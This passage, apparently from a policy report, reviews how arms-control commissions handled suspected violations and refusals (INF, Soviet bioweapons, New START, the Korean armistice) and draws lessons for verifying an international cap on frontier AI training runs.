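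American officials first told Congress about a suspected Russian violation of the INF Treaty in 2011 and began raising it with Russia in 2013, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The State Department publicly found Russia in violation in a 2014 report (quoted in Kristensen, 2014, *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty*), but it did not publish the Russian name of the missile until late 2017. Until then, outsiders had little information with which to assess the finding, and The Moscow Times (2017) called the public American claims vague.

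The U.S. State Department's *Russia's Violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) lists further details that American officials gave Moscow in private, including the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies that built the missile and its launcher. Russia still denied for more than four years that the missile existed. It acknowledged the missile only after Washington published its name, and then claimed that the missile could not fly beyond 500 km. The fact sheet lists five meetings of technical experts between 2014 and 2018, all called by the United States, including two sessions of the INF commission.

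The United States called the 30th session of the INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission, held in Geneva in November 2016, over alleged Russian violations (Reif, *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes*, 2016). Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also sent delegations (U.S. State Department, *Special Verification Commission (INF Treaty) Held 30th Session November 15-16 in Geneva*, 2016). The United States and Russia both raised their concerns but made no progress in resolving them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

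On 8 December 2017 the Trump administration announced that it would begin research on an intermediate-range missile, which the treaty allowed as long as nobody flight-tested it. A day later the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, warned that new American sanctions could derail the commission's second session, as TASS's *New US sanctions likely to derail SVC's meeting on INF Treaty* (2017) reports. The sanctions were a unilateral American measure outside the treaty. The commission met later that month, but the dispute continued.

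Russia maintained that the missile fully complied with the treaty. It accused the United States of breaking the same treaty with its missile-defence and drone programmes, according to the Arms Control Association, and the United States rejected the charge. A commentary in The Moscow Times (2018) called on Moscow to prove its claim about the missile's range and proposed using the INF commission to settle the matter. By then the commission could not send inspectors, because the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and the State Department complained that Russia refused to provide any further information. In January 2019 Russia showed reporters a component of the missile system at an exhibition center near Moscow, but they could learn little about the missile's range from a stationary component.

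In December 2018, NATO's foreign ministers backed the American finding (NATO, 2019), and the United States declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. Russia kept denying the charge. The United States suspended its own obligations on 2 February 2019 and left the treaty on 2 August (Arms Control Association, 2019). The violation may not have been the only reason for leaving. When President Trump announced in October 2018 that he would end the treaty, he also cited the intermediate-range missiles of China, which had never been a party to it (Arms Control Association, *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*).

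The best public evidence about the range came six years after the treaty ended. Reuters' *Exclusive-Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) cites a senior Ukrainian official who said Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August 2025. A military source said one had flown more than 1,200 km. Reuters also examined photographs of debris marked "9M729" from a village more than 600 km from Russian territory, and the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis judged the parts consistent with the missile. A missile fired in 2025 cannot prove what the 2017 version could do, but the American account now looks much stronger than the Russian one.

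Buchheim had told the senators in 1979 that Moscow would tolerate almost any accusation made in private but would react badly to a public one. In the case of the 9M729, Russia responded to years of private evidence only with denials, but publishing the missile's name got it to concede that the missile existed. Confidentiality can help a government back down quietly, but it can also let a government keep denying everything with few consequences.

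### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The largest known violation of the period was of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which is included here only for comparison because no bilateral commission oversaw it. The convention has many parties and no inspections. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own weapons programme. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that also did genuine medical research. Satellites could photograph the buildings but not the fermenters inside, and a fermenter for vaccines looks much like one for anthrax.

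The first strong clue was an accidental anthrax outbreak that killed more than 60 people in April 1979 in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological laboratory. The United States asked for an explanation the following year, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists found this plausible, and the dispute lasted more than a decade.

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. The American and British governments protested privately in 1990, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts denied any weapons work. Ken Alibek, formerly Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said.

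In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet biological weapons programme had existed, and in September the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit one another's biological sites, starting with non-military ones. American and British teams visited Russian facilities in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited American and British ones, including sites of private drug companies. The three governments never agreed on rules for visiting military laboratories, and the talks gradually stopped in the mid-1990s. The main Russian military laboratories stayed closed to foreign inspectors.

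Even after Russia's leadership admitted to a covert biological weapons program, inspectors did not get access to the most important facilities. The Russian visits to drug companies also created a problem for the West, because reciprocal access meant showing a former enemy commercial secrets unrelated to weapons.

### Ambiguities and determined cheating

The delays differ a good deal from case to case:

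| Case | How it came to light | Time to detection | Time from detection to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unfamiliar silos (false alarm)** | American intelligence, 1973 | During construction | Three to four years, until the United States accepted the Soviet explanation |
| **SA-5 radar tests** | American intelligence, 1973–74 | Not public | Up to about two years; the tests stopped soon after the complaint |
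| **Late dismantling of launchers** | American intelligence, then Soviet admission | Around the deadline | Months, with some work unfinished in October 1976 |
| **Krasnoyarsk radar** | American satellites, July 1983 | During construction | Six years, until the Soviet admission |
| **9M729 missile** | American intelligence, by 2011 | Not public | Never; the treaty ended six years after the first complaint to Russia |
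| **Soviet biological weapons (no commission)** | Accident in 1979, defector in 1989 | Four years from the convention's entry into force to the first strong clue, 14 to inside testimony | Three years from the defection to Russia's admission; never for the military laboratories |

The cases fit fairly well with the view that commissions clear up ambiguities but do not stop determined cheating, partly because people label cases by how they ended. In 1974, nobody outside Moscow could have said whether the Soviet tests of the SA-5 radar were an ambiguity or determined cheating. They count as an ambiguity because the Soviets stopped, but if the tests had continued for another ten years, historians would probably call them determined cheating.

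How much the accused state had already invested may explain the outcomes better. The Soviets lost little by stopping a few radar tests, and the launchers they were late in dismantling were obsolete ones they meant to scrap anyway. The Krasnoyarsk radar, however, was a giant building with defenders in the Kremlin, and Russia had started to deploy the 9M729 by early 2017, only a few months after the INF commission first discussed it. This suggests that a commission can stop even a deliberate violation if it hears of it early, while the state has little to lose by backing down and can do so without admitting anything. This is a guess, because there are so few cases and Soviet politics changed so much between them.

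If it is right, a commission would have difficulty handling AI violations, because the time between the first sign of a forbidden training run and the finished model might be a few weeks. None of the disputes in the table ended that quickly, not even the one in which the Soviets confessed before anyone had accused them. Signs that develop more slowly, such as the construction of an undeclared data center, would leave the delegates more time.

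The table also contains only violations that somebody found. Everard quotes Amrom Katz, an American reconnaissance expert: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." If states commit $N$ violations and each has a chance $p$ of being detected, the record will include about $pN$ of them. Five known violations could be five out of six or five out of fifty, so nobody can work out the detection rate from the record.

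The average delay in the table is similarly biased. It is shorter than the true average because a violation from the 1980s that takes fifty years to surface cannot appear yet. The known cases also lean towards things that can be seen by satellite or tracked in flight. The biological programme is the exception, and it became properly known because a few people who had worked in it decided to talk. If Pasechnik had stayed in Leningrad, the programme might well be missing from the table.

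## What happens when a party refuses inspections or talks

A joint commission needs delegations from both governments. If one government stops sending a delegation, the other can request a meeting, cite any deadline in the treaty, propose an emergency session and complain through its embassy. Because the commission acts by consensus, it cannot formally record that a government failed to attend.

After a party refuses, the outcome depends on what the other government does on its own. In the best-documented recent case, New START, Russia stopped the inspections, then the meetings and finally the reports, while insisting it was still keeping to the limits on weapons.

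### New START, 2020 to 2026

The inspections first stopped by mutual agreement, in March 2020, because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The commission met for the last time in October 2021, according to Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. In June 2022 the United States decided not to renew the pause, and on 8 August it told Russia that it intended to carry out an inspection. Russia replied by exempting all of its sites, as *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an article published for the American Society of International Law, recounts. (The article dates the reply to 9 August. The Russian foreign ministry's statement in Interfax's *Russia making sites subject to inspections under New START temporarily unavailable* (2022) has it on the 8th.)

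Russia cited a clause in the treaty's protocol. The clause, quoted in DFNC's *Temporary Measures*, let a party "temporarily exempt" sites from inspection "in exceptional cases" if it explained why. Russia said that American travel and visa restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching the United States, so only the Americans could inspect. Washington answered that the clause covered specific conditions at specific sites and that Russia had named neither. It also denied that anything prevented Russian inspectors from travelling.

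The two sides had arranged a commission session in Cairo for late November 2022 and expected to discuss the inspections there, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. Russia called it off shortly before it was due to start, though accounts differ on whether this was one day or a few days ahead. Deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov cited both technical disputes and the war in Ukraine, and said that arms control was not "immune" to world events, the Arms Control Association reported. He called the move a postponement, but Russia then refused to set a new date. A commission is well suited to settling disputes about flights and visas, so Russia's refusal to meet suggests that travel was not the main obstacle.

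The protocol required a session within 45 days of the date originally proposed, and that deadline passed in January 2023. On 31 January the State Department told Congress that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections and by failing to meet.

President Putin announced on 21 February that Russia was suspending its participation but not withdrawing. His foreign ministry argued that the United States was seeking Russia's "strategic defeat", that this was a fundamental change of circumstances, and that the United States was itself in material breach. Putin's conditions for resuming were that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that arms-control talks include France and Britain, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Russia promised to stay within the numerical limits and keep announcing missile launches. A week later it stopped sending the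 data and other notifications required by the treaty. The United States proposed an emergency session of the commission in March, and Russia promptly refused.

The American response came in steps:

- In March 2023 the United States withheld its own six-monthly data. (In May it published the totals anyway, including 1,419 deployed warheads, "in the interest of transparency".)
- On 1 June it stopped its daily notifications about missiles and launchers and its telemetry on missile tests. It also revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and cancelled standing clearances for Russian aircraft, as an Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado (2023) describes.

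American officials had met their Russian counterparts the week before the June measures, but Moscow did not change course then or later. A State Department official said after the meeting that Moscow had "refused to change their current course" (Arms Control Association, *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*).

In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's limits for one year after the treaty ended. The United States never responded, according to Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed that same day to restore a high-level military dialogue that had lapsed in 2021.

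### What each side could still observe

In 2023, both sides still had their satellites and other remote sensors, and each still announced its ballistic missile launches. They mainly lost information about warheads, which satellites cannot count.

The timing made this worse because Russia had reported 1,549 deployed warheads, against a limit of 1,550, in its last declaration, for September 2022.

The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) explains that Russia's six-monthly declarations gave American inspectors a baseline, and notifications kept it current between declarations. The updates were needed because warheads stop counting when their missile goes into storage or their submarine enters long-term maintenance. Without declarations, notifications or inspections, the department still had "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged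 in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024. But it thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times.

NTI's *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from an American nuclear-risk non-profit, notes that three annual reports in a row could not confirm Russian compliance with the warhead limit, although none detected a breakout. Russia's refusal thus raised the size of the smallest violation the United States could detect. A few extra warheads could escape notice, but several hundred probably could not. The State Department concluded that Russia's conduct did not threaten American national security, and it admitted that full inspections would not have removed all the uncertainty. Deep Cuts' *New START's Uncertain Future* predicted that each side would become less confident in the other's warhead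 count the longer they went without inspections and notifications.

An AI agreement would face the same problem. Satellite photos can show a big data center and its power supply, but not whether the computation inside exceeds a training cap, just as they can show a missile but not its warhead.

### What the other party can do

The most cautious response is to treat the refusal only as a procedural breach. The State Department's report has separate findings on the inspections, the commission, the notifications, the data and the telemetry, and none of them depends on Russia's warhead count. These findings are easy to prove, since nobody disputes that the meetings did not take place, but they don't establish how many warheads Russia had, which is the most important question.

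A bolder government could presume that the refusing party is hiding a substantive violation. The United States did not presume this of Russia under New START. It called the warhead count a "serious compliance concern" and said that it could not determine whether Russia had complied. In a large organisation, the other members can impose consequences on a member they suspect. Wasil and colleagues recount that Syria lost some of its rights under the Chemical Weapons Convention after it used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections. A two-party commission has no other members to vote, so a presumption only affects what the injured government feels entitled to do next.

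The other party will usually want to suspend something in return. The United States presented its steps as proportionate, reversible countermeasures and deliberately did not suspend the treaty itself. This helped it legally because, in the American view, the treaty still bound Russia, so the warhead limit still applied and each missed notification was a new breach. The countermeasures had little practical effect, since withholding information hurts a government only if it wants the information, and Russia had already given up its visits to American bases.

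In September 2022 the United States also tried leverage from outside the treaty, saying it would not negotiate a successor to New START until inspections resumed (Bugos, 2022, *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*). The same tactic had worked on Gorbachev over the Krasnoyarsk radar, but Putin evidently cared less about the next treaty. By June 2023 the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, was offering talks without preconditions, which Russia reportedly also rejected.

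#### Material breach

Suspending or ending the treaty under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties goes further. It requires a material breach by the other party, which means either repudiating the treaty without a legal ground or violating a provision that is essential to its object or purpose. One late report would hardly qualify. Barring every inspector indefinitely probably would, at least if the treaty relied on inspections to work. A state that invokes the article must normally notify the other party and allow three months for objections, except in cases of special urgency. (The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law.)

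No judge decides whether a breach was material. In 2023 Russia accused the United States of a material breach of New START while itself refusing inspections. The United States rejected the charge and called Russia's suspension of the treaty "legally invalid", and the legal argument went no further.

Russia's other argument, about changed circumstances, looks weak. Under Article 62 of the convention, as quoted in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis for the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. Russia could at least use the treaty's preamble to argue that the first condition was met. But it had just promised to keep to the same limits as before, which makes it hard to claim that the war in Ukraine had transformed its obligations. The argument might be stronger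 for an AI agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests that the test could be met if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than its members.

#### Withdrawal

Withdrawal is the last option and an odd response to a refusal, because it also frees the refusing party from the agreement's limits. The United States left the INF Treaty over a banned Russian missile, but it stayed in New START until the treaty ended, while Russia was apparently still observing most of its limits.

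*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawing from an AI agreement, which is roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken so far. The period is meant to let members leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider who starts building. But if one party refuses inspections, four months is a long time for the other to remain bound without seeing what the first is doing. Even a formal withdrawal may be disputed. The United Nations, for example, does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

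These periods are all too long for a fast violation. At the idealised rate used earlier, a thousand racks of AI chips could reach the training cap in 23 days. A government that refused inspections could finish the run, delete the logs and still attend a commission meeting within New START's 45-day limit.

### Neutral inspectors in Korea

The armistice that stopped the Korean War in July 1953 relied on outside inspectors. Its Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission had four members. Switzerland and Sweden represented the side of the United Nations Command, the American-led force in the south, while Poland and Czechoslovakia represented the North Korean and Chinese side. All four counted as neutral because they had not fought in the war, although Poland and Czechoslovakia belonged to the Soviet bloc.

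The armistice barred both sides from building up their forces. They could replace worn-out weapons one for one, but only through five agreed ports of entry on each side, where the commission's inspection teams would check what arrived. The text, available from the USC U.S.-China Institute, gave the teams "complete freedom of movement" in the demilitarized zone between the two armies. But the zone is about four kilometres wide, and neither side needed to bring weapons in through it.

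Everywhere else, the teams could see little without their hosts' help. Jonsson (2006) found that mutual distrust hampered the supervision and that military forces were difficult to inspect, especially in North Korea. The United Nations Command complained that the northern side was bringing in combat aircraft by routes that avoided the ports, and that the Polish and Czechoslovak members kept the teams from investigating. The commission had no tie-breaking vote, so two members could block any inspection.

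Both pairs of members could refuse an inspection. When North Korea shot down a South Korean F-51 fighter north of the demilitarized zone, it asked for a team to inspect the wreckage, and the Swiss and Swedish members refused, according to a telegram published by the U.S. State Department. American officials did not expect North Korea to insist, because they thought it feared that the Swiss and Swedes would leave and the commission would collapse.

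The United States would not have minded. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of the Army to the Commander in Chief* describes an earlier plan to propose dissolving the commission, which the Swiss and Swedes preferred, or else to cut it to at most two teams, both in the demilitarized zone. By May 1956 only three teams were left on each side, according to a news report in Papers Past's *Korean Truce Supervision*, and the United States was telling its allies that the commission should go.

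On 31 May 1956 the United Nations Command announced that it would "provisionally suspend" the armistice provisions on the commission's work in its area. In its report to the United Nations, reproduced by the U.S. State Department, it called this a "remedial step". In 1957 the command also cancelled the ban on new weapons. According to Jonsson, it did so to restore the military balance. In early 1958 the United States brought nuclear-capable weapons into South Korea.

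The side that complained most loudly about obstruction was therefore the side that formally ended the inspections. It probably had good grounds for complaint, but it also had another motive. A chapter title in the U.S. State Department's diplomatic record pairs *U.S. Efforts to Secure the Withdrawal of the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission* with "The Question of the Introduction of Advanced Weapons Into Korea". A government that already wants to escape a limit can use the other side's refusals as a respectable reason for doing so.

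The provisional suspension has lasted seventy years. Swiss and Swedish officers are still at Panmunjom, the truce village on the border, but the commission's control work ended in 1956, according to Dodis, a Swiss research center that publishes diplomatic documents. Jonsson argues that the commission still made a significant contribution to peace with its much smaller mandate. Keeping a few foreign officers between two hostile armies may well be worth something, but it doesn't let either army find out what the other is importing.

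### Talks that stop for unrelated reasons

In August 2022 China cancelled several regular military talks with the United States after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two governments restored military contacts in late 2023 and held a separate meeting on nuclear arms control that November. No further arms-control meeting followed, and in July 2024 China announced that it was suspending those talks, blaming American arms transfers to Taiwan. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) gives the same reason.

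China broke no treaty by calling off the military talks, because it had never promised to keep talking. No one suspected it of hiding a violation, since there was no agreed limit to violate. China was showing displeasure about something else, and closing these channels was a convenient way to do so because China lost little by it.

The United States also broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Such breaks are not always permanent. The Arms Control Association reports that in 2026 Chinese and American officials met quietly at multilateral gatherings to discuss American claims that China had resumed nuclear testing, and that on 19 November the Chinese, Russian and American presidents announced a new dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

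A US-China commission on AI is more likely to stop meeting than to face a confrontation over access to a data center. A crisis over Taiwan could stop its meetings even if both countries were fully complying with the agreement. Requiring both countries to meet would make staying away a breach, but it might not keep them attending, since Russia stayed away from meetings that New START required.

### What a refusal reveals

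A state may refuse an inspection to protect secrets, to bargain over something else or to hide a breach. Russia's refusal fits all three. Putin said Russia could not let Americans into its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies were openly seeking its defeat. He also attached conditions about Ukraine, France and Britain. Russia's last declared warhead count was one below the limit, so a small increase would have put it in breach. The refusal alone doesn't show which reason mattered most, and there may have been more than one.

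How suspicious should the other side become? Let $p$ be the chance, before the refusal, that a state is hiding a violation. Let $v$ be the chance that a violator would refuse the inspection, and $h$ the chance that an honest state would. After a refusal, the chance of a hidden violation is

$$P = \frac{p\,v}{p\,v + (1-p)\,h}.$$

A refusal is much stronger evidence of a violation when honest states have few reasons to refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a violation before the refusal, $p$, is 10%, and that a violator would refuse 60% of the time. If honest states refuse 30% of the time because they worry about secrets, a refusal raises the chance of a violation to only 18%. If honest states refuse just 5% of the time, it rises to 57%.

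Presuming that a party is cheating because it refuses an inspection makes sense only if honest states could accept the inspection rules. Nearly everyone would refuse to let inspectors read a company's weights and source code, so refusing that demand would not be evidence of cheating. A refusal would be much more suspicious if inspectors could ask only narrow questions and the host could conceal everything else.

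Under the formula, it also matters what a state refuses. In a political crisis, honest states and violators are about equally likely to close all their sites to inspectors, so $v$ and $h$ are nearly the same and $P$ stays close to $p$. Russia's exemption of all its sites in 2022 was a refusal of this kind and provided little evidence about any particular base. If a state admits inspectors to nineteen data centers but refuses them entry to a twentieth, that refusal is much stronger evidence of a violation.

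A party that refuses inspections for innocent reasons may still cheat later. Cheating is easier without inspectors, and a government that closed its sites out of anger may notice the opportunity. If there is a 5% chance each year that it starts to cheat, the chance that it has done so after three years is about 14%. Suspicion should therefore grow with the length of the refusal, whatever reason the government first gave.

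A violator that expects a refusal to look guilty will prefer to admit the inspectors and keep the forbidden work somewhere they have no reason to visit.

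## Why parties comply when nobody can punish them

Scholars disagree about how often governments plan their breaches. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that they rarely do. In their view, most breaches come from vague wording, weak administration or delay, and governments can usually resolve them by talking.

Nobody can prove by counting that states generally keep their agreements. Iraq respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and there is no sensible way to turn that into a compliance rate. Still, there are several reasons to expect states to comply. A state need not sign a treaty that goes against its interests. Once it has signed, its officials tend to follow the rule, because reopening the decision takes time and an official who proposes an outright violation must persuade many colleagues. Breaking a promise also has worse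 consequences than doing the same thing without having promised anything. If the Soviet Union had built a nationwide missile defence with no ABM Treaty in force, the United States would have taken some military step in reply. Building one in breach of the treaty would also have damaged relations on every other subject, probably for years.

Vague treaty wording can mislead even careful officials. In the 1980s a legal unit in the Pentagon checked American missile-defence tests against detailed internal rules, and Chayes and Chayes think it did so conscientiously. But the rules were secret, and no Soviet lawyer had approved them. The United States would probably not have accepted Soviet tests cleared under secret Soviet rules.

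Weak administration matters most when a treaty binds states but limits what private companies do. After the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, which were presumably as willing and able as any country to control such exports. An AI cap would also depend on companies. A developer might count two linked jobs as separate training runs, and its government might learn of the mistake only when the other side asked about it. Penalising the government would do little to make developers count more accurately.

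Chayes and Chayes conclude that a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance, much as a motorway can function when most drivers go ten miles an hour over the limit. That standard suits declaration deadlines better than a training cap, because a single run over the cap can defeat its purpose.

### Easy promises

In the best-known reply, *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept the good compliance record but question what it proves. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. Orchestras that have lost most of their rehearsals make no more mistakes than the others because they now play easier pieces, but she overlooks this and concludes that rehearsals are useless.

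States choose which treaties to join and seldom spend years negotiating rules they expect to break, so a good compliance record under an undemanding treaty is weak evidence of how they would behave under a tougher one. Downs and colleagues therefore ask how "deep" a treaty is, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. The SALT I Interim Agreement was shallow because the United States was building no land-based launchers at the time and the Soviet Union could finish the ones it had started. SALT II also demanded little, since it would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%.

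In one model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and can agree to cut them equally. Both gain from the deal, but each would gain more by cheating while the other kept to it, and the temptation grows faster than the benefit as the cuts get deeper. A 5% cut holds if each country responds to cheating by suspending the deal for two periods. Even if the injured country abandons the deal permanently, the deepest cut the two can sustain is about 37%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but in general deeper agreements need stronger punishment. The violator must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gains from the violation, whether or not that loss matches the harm done to the other side.

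Downs and colleagues use "enforcement" broadly to include self-help, such as withholding trade or refusing another agreement, so their argument does not necessarily rule out an agreement without sanctions. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai reads their article as showing that the expectation of punishment helped sustain some Soviet-American arms agreements that had no enforcement clauses.

Some treaty breaches have been plainly deliberate. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s let its members convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American conversions came out closer to 36,000, an excess too large to be explained by a misunderstanding. A Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%.

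The INF Treaty and START are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain, because both made deep cuts without sanctions. They concede that there is "no easy answer", but suspect that the cuts were less deep than they looked because the political system that had been building the missiles was disappearing. This may be right, but it makes their theory hard to test, since a critic can nearly always find a reason why a successful treaty required less than it seemed to. The dispute between the two schools has since died down, according to Simmons, but researchers still struggle to separate a treaty's effect from the reasons states joined it.

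A training cap can change from shallow to deep even if its text stays the same. With the placeholder cap of $10^{27}$ FLOP, everyone complies while no developer wants a run larger than $3 \times 10^{26}$, because the cap doesn't restrict anything they want to do. Once developers want runs of $10^{28}$, the cap forbids the runs they want most. Several years of perfect compliance at the start would therefore be weak evidence of later compliance.

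Compliance also depends on which rule the parties choose. From 1954 to 1978, an international limit on the oil that tankers could discharge at sea had little success. The members then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. Both schools cite this case as evidence. An inspector can see whether a ship has the tanks, which supports the case for transparency, but ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day.

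### Detection and response

In *After Detection—What?* (1961), the American strategist Fred Iklé complained that the debate on disarmament dwelt on how to catch violators. "Yet detecting violations is not enough," he wrote, in a passage that Roberts quotes in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*. He argued that a state also had to know that it, or the rest of the world, could react effectively. Hudson Institute's *Sanctions on Iran Won't Be Cranked Back Up* gives the example of the Rhineland, which Germany openly remilitarised in 1936 in violation of its treaty obligations. Neither Britain nor France took any enforcement action.

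Detection therefore deters only under two conditions. The first concerns time. Let $t_d$ be the time the other party needs to detect a violation, $t_r$ the time it needs to respond, and $t_b$ the breakout time, which is how long the violator needs to turn the breach into an advantage that is hard to reverse. Then

$$t_d + t_r < t_b.$$

Response time covers everything from the first suspicious photograph to an effective countermove, including checking the evidence, hearing the other side's explanation, persuading ministers and acting. Chayes and Chayes recount that Carter administration officials similarly considered verification adequate if the United States could identify significant evasions in time to respond effectively.

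The second condition concerns the stakes. RAND's *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* holds that the risk of detection will not deter a violator unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. Let $q$ be the chance that the other party detects the violation and responds in time, $L$ what the violator then loses, and $G$ what it gains if it gets away with it. Cheating does not pay if

$$qL > (1-q)G, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

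If a party would gain as much from an undetected violation as it would lose from a detected one, the other party has to detect violations more than half the time to deter it. If the gain is four times the loss, it has to detect them more than 80% of the time, and if the gain is nineteen times the loss, more than 95%.

Without sanctions, $L$ is whatever the agreement was worth to the violator, mainly through the other side's restraint, plus any harm from self-help. The violator's reputation also suffers, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* expects reputation to be the great powers' main reason to comply. But the paper notes that reputation is especially valuable if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, which is uncertain. A government that expected one violation to make it largely independent of its partners would not worry much about their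 opinion.

The violator will also discount $L$ if it doubts that the other side will do anything. *Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, a study of nuclear non-proliferation, found that the United States kept some violations quiet where publicity would have undermined the rules. Publicity can make cheating look common and alarm other states into arming. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, goes further and claims that Washington is typically "loath to call out" violations because it wants to protect the arms-control process. That is too sweeping, since Washington complained publicly about Krasnoyarsk for years.

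Ignoring a possible violation can encourage a more serious one. Before building the Krasnoyarsk radar, the Soviets had put other large radars as much as 400 km from the border, which was arguably too far inland for the ABM Treaty, and the United States did not react. Chayes and Chayes report that some observers thought this lack of reaction had encouraged the Soviets to go further at Krasnoyarsk.

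### Sixty sites and one alarm

Some invented numbers show how these chances work out in practice. Suppose that a state has declared 60 data centers, that one of them is in violation, and that the other state may inspect 18 a year, as many as New START allowed. If the inspectors choose at random, the chance that they visit the guilty site in a given year is

$$\frac{18}{60} = 30\%.$$

If they draw a fresh sample every year, the chance over three years is

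$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66\%.$$

Inspectors who never repeat a visit would cover 54 sites in three years and raise the chance to 90%. But a violator that noticed the pattern could move the work to a site the inspectors had just left.

These are only the chances of visiting the right building. If inspectors there recognise the violation four times in five, the chances of detecting it are 24% in one year and 56% in three. All these figures hold only if the violation is still there to find. At the idealised rate used earlier, a thousand racks reach the cap in 23 days. Eighteen inspections a year are about 20 days apart, so roughly one falls within the run, and it has about a 2% chance of going to the right site. This quota might deter a government from keeping hidden missiles for ten years, but it would do little to deter a three-week training run unless the run leaves traces that inspectors can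 still find months later.

False alarms cause a different problem. Say that 5% of parties cheat, and that a monitoring system raises an alarm for 80% of the cheats and 10% of the honest parties. Among 1,000 parties there are 50 cheats, who set off 40 alarms, and 950 honest parties, who set off 95. The chance that an alarm means cheating is therefore

$$\frac{40}{40 + 95} \approx 30\%.$$

A government that suspended the agreement at every alarm would be wrong seven times in ten, even though the system looks fairly accurate, because honest parties far outnumber cheating ones.

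A second check helps a great deal. If it is as accurate as the first and independent of it, two alarms together mean cheating about 77% of the time. A joint commission can provide such a check by asking for records or arranging a visit. The check has to be independent because, if a faulty power meter caused the first alarm, reading the same meter again adds nothing.

Checking also takes time, which counts towards $t_r$, so a government that waits for better evidence responds later. It can wait when breakout takes years, as the United States did over Krasnoyarsk, but if breakout takes weeks, it may have to choose between accusing an honest partner and responding too late.

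### Inspections that reveal too much

More inspections would improve most of these figures, but they may also expose the inspected state's secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control.

They model two states. One can secretly build up its arms, and the other can watch it and respond with a build-up of its own or an attack. Let $\tau$ be the chance that the watching state notices forbidden work in a given period. To deter cheating, $\tau$ has to reach some minimum, $\tau_{min}$, which rises with the temptation to cheat. But inspectors who look for forbidden weapons may also learn where the permitted ones are and how well they work. Above some maximum, $\tau_{max}$, the watching state learns so much that it would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the deal. An agreement that depends on inspections is possible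 only if

$$\tau_{min} \le \tau_{max}.$$

In the model, if inspections revealed only whether each state was complying, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting cheating was and however slow the response. With perfect monitoring, each state would see the other's violation as soon as it began and be no worse off than if there had never been an agreement. Until then, both would save the cost of an arms race.

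Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's main example of inspections that revealed too much. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, mainly because it feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, and Coe and Vaynman think this contributed to the 2003 war.

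Coe and Vaynman find the same problem between the world wars. France wanted inspections to make sure that Germany stayed weaker, and Britain resisted them for fear of exposing gaps in its own forces. The great powers did limit their largest warships, and Coe and Vaynman say this worked because spies could reliably check the limits. They probably overstate how reliable the spies were. The weight of a cruiser was harder to check than the number of battleships, and Downs and colleagues cite the historian Robert Kaufman, who argued that the United States missed most of Japan's violations of the Washington Naval Treaty.

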